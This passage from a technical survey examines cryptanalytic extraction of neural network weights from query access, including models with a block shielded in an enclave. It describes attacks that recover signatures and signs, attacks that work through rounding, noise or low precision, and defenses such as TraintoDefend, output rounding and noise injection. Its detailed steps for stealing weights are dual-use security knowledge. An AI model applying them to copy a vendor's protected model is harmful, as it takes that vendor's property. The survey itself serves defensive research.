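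About half the neurons in the previous layer are off at any given point, and the weights on those neurons have no effect there, so each critical point gives only part of a signature. For a neuron with weights (2, 6, −4, 8), a critical point where the fourth input is off might give (1, 3, −2, ?), and another where the first is off might give (?, 6, −4, 8). The two entries known in both vectors have the same ratio, 3 to −2, which suggests that both vectors come from the same neuron. Doubling the first vector and combining the two gives the whole row.

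Errors grow from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer grew to about 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could ruin the recovery of the third. They added a refinement step that roughly doubles the number of correct bits. With it, they recovered a network of 4,020 parameters and two hidden layers to within 2⁻⁴⁰ on every input.

### Recovering the signs

The sign test from the toy network requires an input that changes one hidden neuron's sum without changing the others'. Such an input generally exists only when the layer has no more neurons than the block has inputs, and deeper layers must keep narrowing in the same way. For other networks, Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination of signs in a layer, or 2²⁵⁶ combinations for 256 neurons.

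Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, replaced that search mainly with a method called the neuron wiggle. It starts at a critical point and changes the input slightly in the direction that moves the target neuron's sum the most. The output should change more on the side where the neuron is on. Other neurons can mask the effect, so they repeat the test at 200 critical points and take the majority answer. On a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each, they found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. That experiment assumed that the attacker already had the signatures.

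A second method from the same paper suits an enclave block with one hidden layer. When a hidden layer feeds directly into the final linear layer, its neurons have the same outgoing weights for every input. Canales-Martínez and colleagues use this to write linear equations whose solution gives all of that layer's signs at once. The method doesn't require the layer to be narrower than its input, so widening a block's only hidden layer would not hide its signs.

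Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) showed in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* that the attack's bottleneck was recovering signatures rather than signs. When they ran the two steps together, signatures took nearly all the time, and in their larger models finding the signs took as little as 0.002% of it. They also found that 15 votes per neuron worked about as well as 200, because the remaining errors came from neurons whose weights were close to those of their neighbors. More votes did not help with those neurons, so they postponed the decisions on them to a later step. They extracted a network of 16,721 parameters with two hidden layers, trained to read handwritten digits, in 98 minutes, compared with at least 150 before.

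### Going past three layers

Carlini's and Foerster's groups both failed to get past the third layer. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) traced the failure to two problems. First, the equations for a signature can have too many solutions. For example, in a network eight neurons wide, if only four neurons in the first layer are on, small input changes can move any later layer's activations in at most four independent directions. A neuron with six active inputs then has six unknown weights but only four useful equations. Their attack adds more equations to make up the difference. Second, signatures from deeper layers can look as though they belong to the layer under attack, so their attack filters these out.

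With these changes, Liu and colleagues extracted networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons using only their inputs and scores. The copies recovered almost all the weights, and their outputs were within 0.036% of the original's on 73% of the input space and imprecise or wrong on the rest. Their attack is the first complete one whose running time grows only polynomially, but the networks were small, with only a few hundred weights after the first layer.

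### What the attacks still assume

All the attacks above assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and their widths. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, recover these by guessing a layer's width and raising the guess one neuron at a time. Suppose the true width is 8 and the guess is 10. The attacker keeps the ten most frequent signatures, of which the last two are spurious. Each row of the recovered weights for the next layer then ends in two zeros, because the network doesn't use the spurious neurons. The sign test is a second check, because it fails for every neuron if the guess is too small. Shen and colleagues tested complete attacks both on networks that widen with depth and on ones that narrow. The assumption of a known architecture was already weak for networks running on a device, because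 attackers can often infer the architecture there.

The restriction to ReLU is more fundamental, because the methods of Carlini and colleagues and Canales-Martínez and colleagues need sharp bends in the activation function. They extend to leaky ReLU, which has a small slope below zero instead of a flat stretch, but not to a sigmoid. GELU is smooth too, so the blocks in GPT-2 have no critical points for these attacks to find. This is little reassurance for a vendor, because researchers are working on extracting other kinds of networks. A 2026 paper on breaking a defense, discussed below, cites two papers from the same year on networks with other activation functions, and others on convolutional networks, max pooling and the attention layers of language models.

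The first attacks also used 64-bit outputs and full scores. Researchers have since developed attacks that use rounded outputs, 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, or labels alone.

Size remains the largest gap between the experiments and a commercial model. The first layer is the easiest to recover, and Carlini and colleagues recovered one with 100,352 weights. Complete attacks on networks with two or more hidden layers have mostly covered thousands of parameters, or tens of thousands when nearly all were in the first layer. The block of two 512 × 512 layers from the previous section is larger but has only one hidden layer, so it is much closer to the easy case of recovering a first layer.

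### What changes at an enclave boundary

To recover the weights of layer 9 from a remote service, an attacker must first recover layers 1 to 8, and errors grow along the way. At an enclave boundary, the attacker can start at the shielded block's own input and read its output before the later open layers process it. If a 50-layer network has a single linear–ReLU–linear block in the enclave, the attacker therefore only has to recover a network with one hidden layer.

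The enclave could reject negative inputs, because an earlier ReLU never produces any. This rules out some probes, but an attacker can still detect a crease where it crosses the permitted region. The copy can omit any neuron that is off for all permitted inputs. A neuron that is on for all of them acts as a linear term, which the next layer can absorb, as Canales-Martínez and colleagues point out.

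The attacker also sees a whole output vector, where a remote user might see a few scores. Most earlier attacks use one output at a time, but all the rows of the slope difference are multiples of the same weights, so a block with 512 outputs gives up to 512 measurements of each neuron's direction from the same queries. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) combines them by finding the single direction that best fits all the rows, which makes the estimate more accurate, especially in 32-bit arithmetic. A crease that hardly changes one output can still show clearly in another, as with the toy network's cat and dog scores.

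If the neuron is in the last hidden layer, the columns of the same table give its outgoing weights. In the toy network, the dog score's slope change was half the cat score's at the first crease and minus half at the second, matching the ratios in the last layer's weights. Abad and colleagues say this does not directly strengthen complete attacks, since least squares already recovers the last layer easily. But for a block with one hidden layer, a single critical point gives both a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, leaving only the scale, the sign and the last layer's biases to find.

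### Training neurons to resemble one another

Vendors can also try to make the weights themselves hard to extract. Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, propose TraintoDefend, which adds a penalty during training for differences between the weights of neurons in the same layer:

training loss + λ · Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²,

where the sum runs over chosen pairs of neurons and λ sets the strength. The idea is that similar neurons switch at the same time, so the change in slope at a crease mixes several neurons' weights and the attacker can't separate them. The penalty costs nothing when the network runs, and Kurian and Aysu recommend applying it only to the first layer, since an attacker who fails there cannot peel any further.

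On small digit-reading networks, the defense changed accuracy by between −0.92 and +0.83 percentage points. The existing attack extracted the unprotected networks in 14 minutes to 4 hours, but failed to extract the protected ones within a 48-hour limit. Kurian and Aysu also estimated the attack's chance of success from the share of inputs that fall between two neurons' creases. For one network, the defense cut this estimate from 0.74 to 0.0017.

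Their explanation has a gap. They call the mixed signature wrong in a worked example where two neurons have the same weights w. But the slope then changes by (c₁ + c₂)w, which still points along w, so an attacker can replace the pair with one neuron without changing the network's outputs. Mixing can hide a direction only if the neurons differ, and then their creases lie in different places, so the attacker can usually cross one at a time. The share of inputs between two creases is a poor measure of how hard this is, because the attacker starts on one crease and takes a tiny step instead of picking inputs at random.

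A step crosses a second crease only if another neuron's sum is closer to zero than the step can move it. In *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They tried about 1.6 million steps around the critical points of six protected networks, at each of five step lengths. At lengths up to 10⁻⁴·⁵, no step crossed two first-layer creases. At 10⁻⁴, 15 steps did, all in one network. It happened in all six networks only at 10⁻³, in about 1% of steps overall.

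The defense instead worked because the old attack grouped critical points incorrectly. The attack groups points by comparing their normalized weights, and with 784 inputs it counted two points as a match if as few as ten weights agreed. Because the defense had made the weights similar, points from different neurons passed this test. One false match merges two whole groups, and in the widest network all 64 first-layer neurons ended up mixed together.

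Wu and colleagues replaced that test with one they call SimBreak. It finds the scale factor that best aligns two signatures across all the weights they share, and accepts a match only if the remaining mismatch is small and the biases also agree under the same factor. On the same six networks, SimBreak raised recovery of the first-layer signatures from 0% to 100%, with a relative error of at most 2⁻²², about 0.0000002.

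SimBreak's experiments recover only first-layer signatures, so they don't show a complete extraction. The signs might still be hard to recover, because Foerster and colleagues found that the neuron wiggle often picks the wrong sign with high confidence for neurons that lie close to others. But the protected networks have 784 inputs and at most 64 neurons in the first layer, so an attacker could probably use the exact test from the toy network, changing one neuron's sum while keeping the others fixed. When the neurons are more similar, that change has to be larger and small errors in the signatures matter more.

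## Rounding the exposed values

Rounding removes the fine digits that cryptanalytic extraction reads. The enclave fixes a rounding step Δ, the gap between neighboring values that a rounded output can take, and releases

Δ · round(f(x)/Δ)

instead of f(x). With a step of 0.5, an output of 5.13 leaves the enclave as 5, and 5.31 leaves as 5.5. The block computes exactly as before, and the released value is never more than half a step from the true one.

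### Three things called quantization

Engineers use the word quantization for three different operations, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

With rounding, the attacker observes a step function. As the attacker moves the input along a line, the released value stays constant until f passes the midpoint between two multiples of Δ, then jumps by Δ. A very short move usually reveals nothing because the released value doesn't change.

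To save memory, a vendor can round each weight to the nearest value on a grid and then run the network as usual. The output is still a piecewise linear function of the input, so an attacker who measures its slopes recovers the rounded weights, which are the ones the vendor ships. *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a spring 2026 MIT course report by Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, compares rounding the weights with rounding the outputs. The original attack stayed nearly perfect with weights rounded to as few as 16 bits and failed only at 8, whereas rounding the outputs to 32 bits was enough to stop it.

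A known grid can even help the attacker. Suppose the 512-input layer stores its weights in 8 bits over the range −0.2 to 0.2, which puts neighboring values 0.0016 apart. An attacker whose estimates are off by 1% of a typical weight can round each estimate to the nearest grid value and recover about 92% of the weights exactly. With estimates off by 0.5%, only about 100 of the 262,144 weights would be wrong.

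A processor computing in low precision rounds after every multiplication and addition, so a small product can be lost when it is added to a large running total. Graphics cards often run networks in 16-bit floating point, which keeps about three significant digits. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues explain in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) that neighboring 16-bit values are about 0.001 apart between 1 and 2, and about 0.008 apart between 8 and 16. In their simulations, changing a weight to the next 16-bit value left its product with the input unchanged about a quarter of the time.

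A computer's output can take only finitely many values. But in low-precision arithmetic, the output accumulates hundreds of small errors, each of which depends on the running total, so the results scatter around the true line instead of rising in even steps.

A vendor can return coarse outputs while still computing in high precision, and attack papers often assume this setup. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes an attack that needs only the winning class label, the coarsest possible output, but assumes that the network computes in 64 bits. Such an attack may still fail if the network computes in lower precision.

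### Regression on rounded values

Rounding adds small errors to the outputs used in a regression attack. If the true output is equally likely to lie anywhere between two neighboring steps, the rounding error is uniform between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, with mean zero and standard deviation Δ/√12, or about 0.29Δ. This standard deviation replaces s in the least-squares error formula for a single linear layer.

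The outputs in the 512-input example have a typical size of 1. The table assumes that the enclave rounds them to evenly spaced values between −8 and 8.

| Bits | Rounding step | Typical error | Pairs for 1% weight error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0625 | 0.018 | About 2,200 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.072 | About 27,000 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.29 | About 430,000 |

Removing one bit doubles the step and quadruples the number of spare pairs. Larger inputs reduce that number, as they do for any error of fixed size. Doubling the inputs rarely pushes the outputs beyond 8, and it cuts the 4-bit figure to about 107,000 pairs.

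The approximation breaks down when the outputs do not span several rounding steps. At 4 bits, an input with a single 1 in position j reveals nothing useful, because it returns a weight of about 0.044, which rounds to 0. For normally distributed inputs and zero biases, a step equal to the outputs' typical size, as at 4 bits, causes no noticeable distortion. When the step is twice that size, the recovered weights are 1.4% too small on average. At 2 bits the step is four times the typical size, and the recovered weights shrink to 43% of their true values. Collecting more pairs does not correct this. But all of a neuron's weights shrink by the same factor, so the attacker still learns their direction and can correct the scale separately. Real activations are not normally distributed, so the distortion may be less regular in practice.

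Rounding error also differs from random error because it is the same each time an input is repeated, unless the enclave randomizes the rounding, which makes it a form of added noise. Repeating a query is therefore useless, but an attacker who can choose inputs can search for those where the rounded output jumps. At a jump, the true output is halfway between two multiples of Δ, however coarse the step is. Starting from two inputs with different rounded outputs, the attacker can approach a jump by repeatedly halving the distance between them, as in the search for critical points. Twenty halvings locate the jump to within about a millionth of the original distance.

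Each jump gives one nearly exact linear equation for one neuron. An attacker who uses twice the minimum number of jumps, to keep small errors from growing, needs about 10 million queries for the 512-input layer and recovers the weights to about one part in a million. Treating 4-bit rounding as noise would require more than 40 trillion pairs for the same accuracy. Restricting the inputs to a coarse grid would stop the halving sooner.

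*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes the earliest experiments with rounding. The attack targeted cloud services that returned class probabilities and solved equations for the weights, much like regression on a linear layer followed by a sigmoid or softmax. One service, BigML, already rounded its probabilities to 5 decimal places. In tests on softmax models, rounding to 4 or 5 places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to 2 or 3 places made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies trained on labels alone.

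Rounding to two decimal places hinders an attacker because a sigmoid maps large sums to nearly equal outputs. A reported 0.50 means that the neuron's sum is within 0.02 of zero, but a reported 0.99 means that it is between 4.2 and 5.3, and 1.00 gives only a lower limit.

Rounding hinders distillation least, because training already works with imprecise targets. At 8 bits, the mean squared rounding error is 0.0003, compared with a mean squared output of 1. At 4 bits the error is 0.08, which is substantial, but training on more examples averages much of it out.

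### Measuring slopes on a staircase

Rounding hinders an attack more when the block hides a nonlinearity, because the attacker has to measure slopes and compare them. Noman and colleagues tested this with a step of 2^(1−N), where N is the number of bits, and did not limit the range of the outputs. The step is about 0.0000000005 at 32 bits and 0.008 at 8 bits. Their 8-bit step is eight times finer than the 8-bit step in the regression example, which had to cover the range from −8 to 8.

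They ran the original attack on three small networks, each trained from three different random starting points. It succeeded in 8 of 9 runs with 64-bit outputs and in none at 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. At 32 bits, rounding changed the outputs by about one part in 10 billion, so the defense seemed to work without any meaningful loss of accuracy.

Noman and colleagues say the attack fails at 32 bits because rounding erases the output changes it measures, which are about 10⁻¹¹. This cannot be the whole explanation, because by their own formula the measurement at a crease gives a signal of about 10⁻⁶ for typical weights, some 2,000 times the rounding step. Fixed tolerances in the original code may account for part of the failure. If so, better tuning could make the attack work at 32 bits.

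They then wrote an attack for rounded outputs. Where the original moves the input as little as possible, this one moves it as far as it can without leaving a flat piece. For a point x, a direction d and a distance R, it estimates the slope as

[f_r(x + Rd) − f_r(x − Rd)] / (2R),

where f_r is the rounded output. Each of the two outputs is wrong by at most Δ/2, so the slope is wrong by at most Δ/(2R), and a longer interval gives a better estimate. The attack lengthens the interval until the outputs at its ends are at least 64 steps apart, which keeps the error to 1/64 of the slope, or about 1.5%.

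In the toy network, with x₂ held at 1, the cat score is 2x₁ − 1 whenever x₁ is above 2. Suppose the enclave rounds the scores to whole numbers. Moving 0.1 each way from x₁ = 10 gives a score of 19 both times, so the estimated slope is 0. Moving 4.1 each way gives 11 and 27, so the estimate is 1.95, close to the true slope of 2. Moving 20 each way takes x₁ down to −10, past both creases, and the estimate drops to 0.88.

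The interval can't grow indefinitely, because once it crosses a crease, the estimate blends two slopes, and lengthening the interval further makes the estimate worse. The attack checks for creases by querying the midpoint, where the output should be the average of the two end values if the function is straight. But the check tolerates a mismatch of 10% of the difference between the end values, so a crease in the middle where the slope rises by half can go undetected. Coarser rounding requires a longer interval, and if the rounding is coarse enough, no suitable interval fits inside a single linear piece.

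Once the attack can estimate slopes, it compares them at points along random lines and treats each sizable change as a candidate signature. It then follows the usual steps of grouping the candidates, finding the signs and fitting the last layer by least squares. The table gives the number of successful runs for two networks with one hidden layer.

| Inputs, hidden neurons, outputs | 32, 24 and 20 bits | 18 bits | 16 bits | 14, 12, 10, 8 and 4 bits |
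|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 10, 1 | 9 of 9 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 15 |
| 40, 20, 1 | 9 of 9 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 15 |

Their abstract claims success in every run at 18 bits or more, but the table contains one failure at 18.

Even when rounding does not stop the attack, it increases the number of queries needed. Extracting a network with 80 inputs and 40 hidden neurons (3,281 parameters) took 7.7 million queries at 32 bits and 12.2 million at 18 bits. With exact outputs, Carlini and colleagues needed about 3 million queries for a network 30 times larger.

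### Is 16 bits a safe setting?

Noman and colleagues conclude that a vendor should round to 16 bits or fewer. They call 8 bits safe and write in their discussion that neither attack succeeds at that precision. Their own results only weakly support these claims. The attack succeeded once at 16 bits on the larger network in the table. They also ran it once on a network with two hidden layers of 15 neurons, where it met their standard for success at 32, 16 and 8 bits and failed only at 4.

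In the two-hidden-layer run, the copy's relative error was 11.7% at 32 bits, 12.2% at 16 and 11.4% at 8, even though the rounding step at 8 bits is 16 million times the step at 32 bits. Something other than rounding presumably limited the copy's accuracy. The last least-squares fit may be partly responsible, because it can produce passable scores even when the hidden weights are quite wrong.

Their standard for success is also loose. They count a copy as useful if its average error is under 50% of the original's average output, and a copy that always output zero would have an error of 100%. At 32 bits, the best copies had errors of around 0.01%, but the copy of the 3,281-parameter network was off by 12%. With exact outputs, the original attack reaches errors of less than a millionth. Rounding to 32 bits may therefore prevent a functionally equivalent copy but still allow a usable one.

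The geometric limit on the interval is real, but it probably doesn't explain the failures at 16 bits. At 16 bits, 64 steps amount to an output change of only 0.002. The outputs of these networks are around 1 in size, and a network with ten hidden neurons should have flat pieces much longer than such a small change requires, unless its slopes are tiny. At 8 bits, 64 steps amount to 0.5, and the pieces may well be too short. Noman and colleagues varied several of the attack's settings at 16 bits and never got the error below 60%, but the settings they list control the number of lines and points and the grouping of candidates, not the length of the interval.

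Their attack counts the steps between the two ends of an interval. An attacker could do better by finding the exact positions of the jumps through repeated halving, as with a linear layer. With the toy network's scores rounded to whole numbers, the cat score jumps from 3 to 4 at x₁ = 2.25 and from 4 to 5 at x₁ = 2.75, so the slope is exactly 1/0.5 = 2. Two jumps inside a piece would be enough, so the interval could be much shorter than one that spans 64 steps.

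Far from the origin, the biases matter very little, so the pieces of a block with one hidden layer also widen in proportion to the distance. Inputs 1,000 times larger allow intervals about 1,000 times longer, which makes the slope error about 1,000 times smaller. An enclave can prevent this by rejecting oversized inputs or by clipping its outputs to a fixed range. An 8-bit output clipped to between −8 and 8 can rise by at most 255 steps over any interval. Noman and colleagues did not clip, so their bit counts do not carry over directly to hardware that stores each output in 8 bits.

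Wu and colleagues, who broke the TraintoDefend training penalty, judge that limiting output precision does not generally prevent cryptanalytic extraction, citing the MIT report and the attacks that use only labels. They are probably right, but the direct evidence on rounding is one piece of coursework on single-output networks with at most a few thousand parameters, trained on random data. It supports treating 32-bit rounding as no defense against an attacker who adapts, but it does not establish a safe setting or show that an attacker can copy a block of commercial size through 16-bit rounding.

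### When the arithmetic is coarse too

Abad and colleagues (September 2026) studied networks that compute in low precision and don't round their output separately. The networks had 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons. Some had random weights, and others had learned to read handwritten digits with 92% accuracy. The researchers ran each network in 64-bit, 32-bit and 16-bit floating point. They started every method from the same estimated critical point of a neuron, so the comparison measures only how well each method recovers that neuron's weights and bias.

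The baseline follows Carlini and colleagues and uses one output. Abad and colleagues' new method makes a combined estimate from all the outputs. They also tried it with the longest possible intervals, an idea they trace to the MIT report. For the trained networks, the table gives the median of the largest error in any weight or the bias, after scaling each neuron's weight vector to length 1.

| Method | 64-bit | 32-bit | 16-bit | Queries at 64-bit |
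|---|---|---|---|---|
| One output | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0041 | 0.22 | 6,268 |
| All outputs, short intervals | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00082 | 0.22 | 1,570 |
| All outputs, longest intervals | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.049 | 0.25 | 55,445 |

In 64-bit arithmetic, every method recovers the neuron almost perfectly. In 32-bit arithmetic, using all the outputs with short intervals makes the error five times smaller with a quarter of the queries. The improvement comes from combining the outputs, which made the error in the weights' direction about 13 times smaller for random networks and 18 times smaller for trained ones than reading the direction from a single output of the same measurements.

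Long intervals helped in 64-bit arithmetic but made results worse in 32-bit. The method compares slopes to check whether an interval has crossed a crease, and arithmetic errors can hide a change in slope. Abad and colleagues compared the accepted intervals with the networks' true activation patterns. None of the 14,400 intervals accepted in 64-bit arithmetic crossed a crease. In 32-bit arithmetic, 55% of accepted intervals crossed one for random networks and 44% for trained networks. The adapted attack on rounded outputs relies on a similar check, so it could have the same problem on a network that also computes in 32 bits. Noman and colleagues computed in 64 bits throughout.

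At 16 bits the attack mostly stops working. Only 2.4% of attempted crossings were usable in random networks and 1.1% in trained ones, compared with 97% or more at 32 bits. For the few usable crossings in trained networks, the one-output and short-interval methods both recovered directions that were off by about 50 degrees. In random networks, the direction was off by 42 degrees with one output and 18 degrees with all of them, and a slower method that corrects its first estimate got within 7 degrees. These figures come from 44 trials on random networks and 20 on trained ones.

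Abad and colleagues limit their claims to this one step of an attack. They did not have each method find the critical points itself, recover the signs or build a complete copy. The method also needs the raw output vector, which an undefended enclave boundary exposes.

Low-precision arithmetic does little to protect a linear layer that is alone in the enclave. In the 512-input example, summing the products in 16-bit arithmetic might leave an error of roughly 0.003 in each output. By the least-squares formula, an attacker would then need about 560 pairs to recover the weights to within 1%, only about 50 more than with exact outputs.

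## Adding random noise to the exposed values

To add random noise, the enclave computes f(x), draws a vector e of random numbers with average zero, and releases f(x) + e. The error can differ each time the owner repeats an input, whereas rounding always produces the same error. Unlike a mask, the noise is never removed, so the open layers have to compute on the noisy values.

### How the enclave draws the noise

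Fresh noise is a new draw for every query. If layer 2 of the toy network releases its first activation, 5, with fresh noise of typical size 0.5, the owner might read 5.31, then 4.62, then 5.08 for the same input.

With input-fixed noise, the enclave feeds the input and a secret key into a keyed hash, a function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, and generates e from the output. The owner then reads 5.31 every time they repeat the input. Without the key, they can't compute the noise and subtract it.

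Shaped noise is larger in some directions than in others. The designer makes it large in directions that barely affect the later layers' output and small in directions that would change the answer. In the toy network, "cat" beats "dog" whenever 0.5a₁ + 3a₂ − 1 is positive, where a₁ and a₂ are the activations leaving layer 2. Moving the activations along the direction (6, −1) leaves that quantity unchanged. If the enclave released (8, −0.5) instead of (5, 0), the scores would change from 5 and 3.5 to 7 and 5.5, with "cat" still ahead by 1.5. Shaped noise can be fresh or input-fixed.

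### Averaging fresh noise away

If the noise has typical size s, the average of m repeats of the same query is off by about s/√m. With s = 0.5, 100 repeats reduce the error to 0.05 and 10,000 reduce it to 0.005, so each extra digit of precision requires 100 times as many queries.

*Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on services that add noise to their answers. For a linear model with d inputs, the attacker picks d + 1 independent queries, sends each one r times, averages the answers and solves for the weights and the bias. The attacker doesn't need to know the noise level in advance, because they can start with r = 2 and keep doubling it until the 95% confidence interval for each average is short enough. In a test on a spam filter with 46 inputs, the copied model agreed with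 the original on 69.90% of test emails at 17 repeats and on 89.94% at 36. That test measured how soon monitoring tools detected the attack, so it doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

A regression attack doesn't need to repeat inputs, because each new input gets its own noise and least squares averages the noise across all of them. In the 512-input example, noise with half the spread of the outputs gives s = 0.5 in the earlier error formula, so a weight error of 10% takes about 13,300 pairs and 1% takes about 1.3 million. If the attacker spends the same n queries on fewer inputs and sends each one m times, the n − 513 in that formula becomes n − 513m, so repeats never reduce the error. With 1.3 million queries and 100 repeats of each input, the error rises only from 1% to 1.02%.

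If the enclave accepts inputs ten times larger, the 1.3 million falls to about 13,300. The earlier convolution with 64 input channels, where one query gives many equations, would take about 1,400 queries.

If a ReLU follows the linear layer inside the enclave, noise hides the zeros, so the owner can no longer just drop the pairs in which a neuron was off. The owner can instead fit the formula ReLU(w·x + b), starting from a plain linear fit, which gives weights in the right direction when the inputs are normally distributed. About half the pairs carry information about each neuron, so 1% accuracy takes about 2.6 million pairs.

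Noise on a hard label means sometimes naming the wrong class. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, proved that this fails for two-class models if the label is right more than half the time on every input. The attacker repeats each query and takes the majority answer. If the label is wrong with probability at most ρ and the attack would need q queries without noise, the number of queries grows by a factor of

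8 / (1 − 2ρ)² · ln(q/δ),

where δ is a small allowed chance of failure. For ρ = 0.1, q = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the factor is about 170. Better algorithms do without the logarithm. At Amazon's prices, Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed $0.09 of queries to extract most linear classifiers without a defense and $3.65 when the service flipped labels at a constant rate.

A majority vote fails on inputs where the service answers wrongly more than half the time, so another defense concentrates its errors on certain inputs. It draws a slightly different classifier for every query, which mostly affects inputs near the boundary between the classes. In tests, this resisted attackers who chose each query based on earlier answers, but it failed against an attacker who trained on a batch of labeled inputs.

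### Fixing the noise to the input

Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2026) suggest in *ADAGE*, a defense for networks that process graphs, giving the same query the same noise. This prevents an attacker from averaging the error away by repeating a query, but different inputs still get unrelated noise. Against a regression attack over distinct inputs, input-fixed noise therefore works exactly like fresh noise, and the attack still needs 1.3 million pairs.

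Deriving the noise from a hash of the input, so that repeated queries get the same noise, is easy to get wrong. If the owner changes the seventh digit of one input value, the hash produces entirely new noise while f(x) hardly changes. The owner can then average out the noise over a thousand such near-copies, just as over a thousand repeats with fresh noise. It is worse to round the input before hashing it so that neighboring inputs share the same noise, because the owner can subtract two outputs to cancel the noise. This leaves the exact difference f(x′) − f(x), which gives the exact slope of the block between those points.

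The enclave can close this gap by also running the layers on the rounded input. This limits the owner to a grid of inputs, and near-copies return identical answers. But when each input has 512 values, even a coarse grid has more points than a regression attack could use.

### Shaping the noise

Shaped noise falls in directions the open layers ignore, so an owner who reads those layers can work out which combinations of the exposed values it leaves unchanged. In the toy network, 0.5a₁ + 3a₂ is 2.5 for both (5, 0) and (8, −0.5), so the owner gets one noise-free number from every query. If the shielded block is a single linear layer, regression on that number gives the matching combination of the hidden weights exactly. An owner who doesn't know the noise's shape can estimate it by fitting the layer once and checking in which directions the leftover errors are small.

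The noise hides only the part of the hidden layer that doesn't affect the model's answers, so it doesn't hinder an attacker who wants a working copy for the same task. It may make retraining the stolen layers for a different task much harder, since the new task could depend on the directions the noise has covered.

In *QUEEN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) instead choose the errors in a classifier's final probabilities to hinder copying. Their defense tracks how thoroughly the queries have covered the central region of each class, because they found that examples from that region are the most useful for training a copy. Once coverage of a class passes a threshold, the service returns altered probabilities that would push a copy's training in the reverse direction. The vendor chooses these probabilities by estimating what the copy would answer, using a set of stand-in copies trained beforehand.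 Chen and colleagues consider the greatest threat to be an attacker who learns to recover the clean probabilities from the altered ones.

### Stochastic rounding

Stochastic rounding picks one of the two neighboring values at random. With a step of 0.5, it turns 5.13 into 5 with probability 74% and into 5.5 with probability 26%, so the average is 5.13. The noise is fresh each time, and its size depends on where the value lies between the steps. For values spread evenly between steps, the typical error is Δ/√6, or about 0.41Δ, compared with 0.29Δ for ordinary rounding. In the 4-bit example, a regression attack needs about 850,000 pairs to reach a 1% weight error, twice as many as with ordinary rounding.

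At very coarse settings, stochastic rounding helps the attacker. The rounded values are correct on average, so the recovered weights don't shrink as they do under ordinary 2-bit rounding, and about 11 million pairs reduce the error to 1%.

Stochastic rounding removes the sharp jumps that an attacker could locate by binary search. The output varies randomly between two neighboring values, with probabilities that change gradually with the input. Estimating a value to within a thousandth of a rounding step can take 250,000 repeats of one query. If the enclave makes the random choice with a keyed hash of the input, repeating a query reveals nothing new, and the attacker has to use regression instead.

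### Why cryptanalytic extraction suffers more

An attacker who fits a single linear layer can use inputs that lie far apart, because one formula holds everywhere. Cryptanalytic extraction compares nearby points, where the true outputs barely differ. At a critical point, fresh noise of size s on each output makes the bend formula, which divides by the small step ε, wrong by about

√6 · s / ε.

The table applies this to the toy network's cat score at the critical point (0.5, 1), along the x₁ direction, with s = 0.5. The true bend is 2.

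| Step ε | Typical error of one measurement | Repeats for a 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1.2 million | 3.75 quadrillion |
| 0.1 | 12 | 375,000 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 1,700 |

The attacker can take a step of at most 1.5, since the other neuron's crease lies at x₁ = 2. Creases are closer together in larger blocks. With 512 inputs, 512 hidden neurons, random weights and zero biases, a straight line through typical inputs crosses a crease about every 0.14 units, while the inputs are about 23 units long. If the outgoing weights are also about 0.044 in size, one crease bends one output by roughly 0.0003 over that distance. The three noisy readings have a combined error of 1.2. To measure one weight of one neuron, the attacker would need about 20 million repeats to reduce the noise to the size of the bend. Combining all 512 outputs could reduce the number of repeats to about 39,000.

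Noise also disrupts the search for critical points, because one wrong comparison of slopes sends the search into the wrong half of the interval.

Noise doesn't protect the block from an attacker who will accept an approximate copy. If the attacker knows the block's architecture, they can train a network of the same shape on widely spread inputs and their noisy outputs. The noise averages out across queries, much as it does in a regression attack.

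### Repeating queries when training a copy

Two experiments seem to contradict the √m rule, because repeats did little for a copy in one and ruined it in the other.

Xu and colleagues worked with graph neural networks, which classify items partly by their links to other items, such as research papers that share an author. Their defense divides the training graph into communities of closely linked items and tracks the share τ of communities that a user's queries have touched. When the network releases its internal activations, the defense adds fresh noise of size

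σ = λ · (e^(ln(α/λ) · τ/β) − 1).

The experiments on ACM, a set of 3,025 papers, used λ = 0.000001, α = 1 and β = 40%, which gives noise of 0.001 for a user who has touched 20% of the communities and 1 for a user who has touched 40%. When the network returns class probabilities, the defense instead swaps the top class with a random one. The probability of a swap rises from under 1% at τ = 25% to 50% at τ = 50%.

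The defense reduced the accuracy of copies of one network trained on the activations of 226 papers from 87.26% to 31.96%. Repeating each query up to 200 times made no real difference. The copies improved at 1,000 repeats, but at 2,000 they were still about 14% less accurate than copies of an undefended network. On other datasets, 1,000 repeats were enough for high accuracy.

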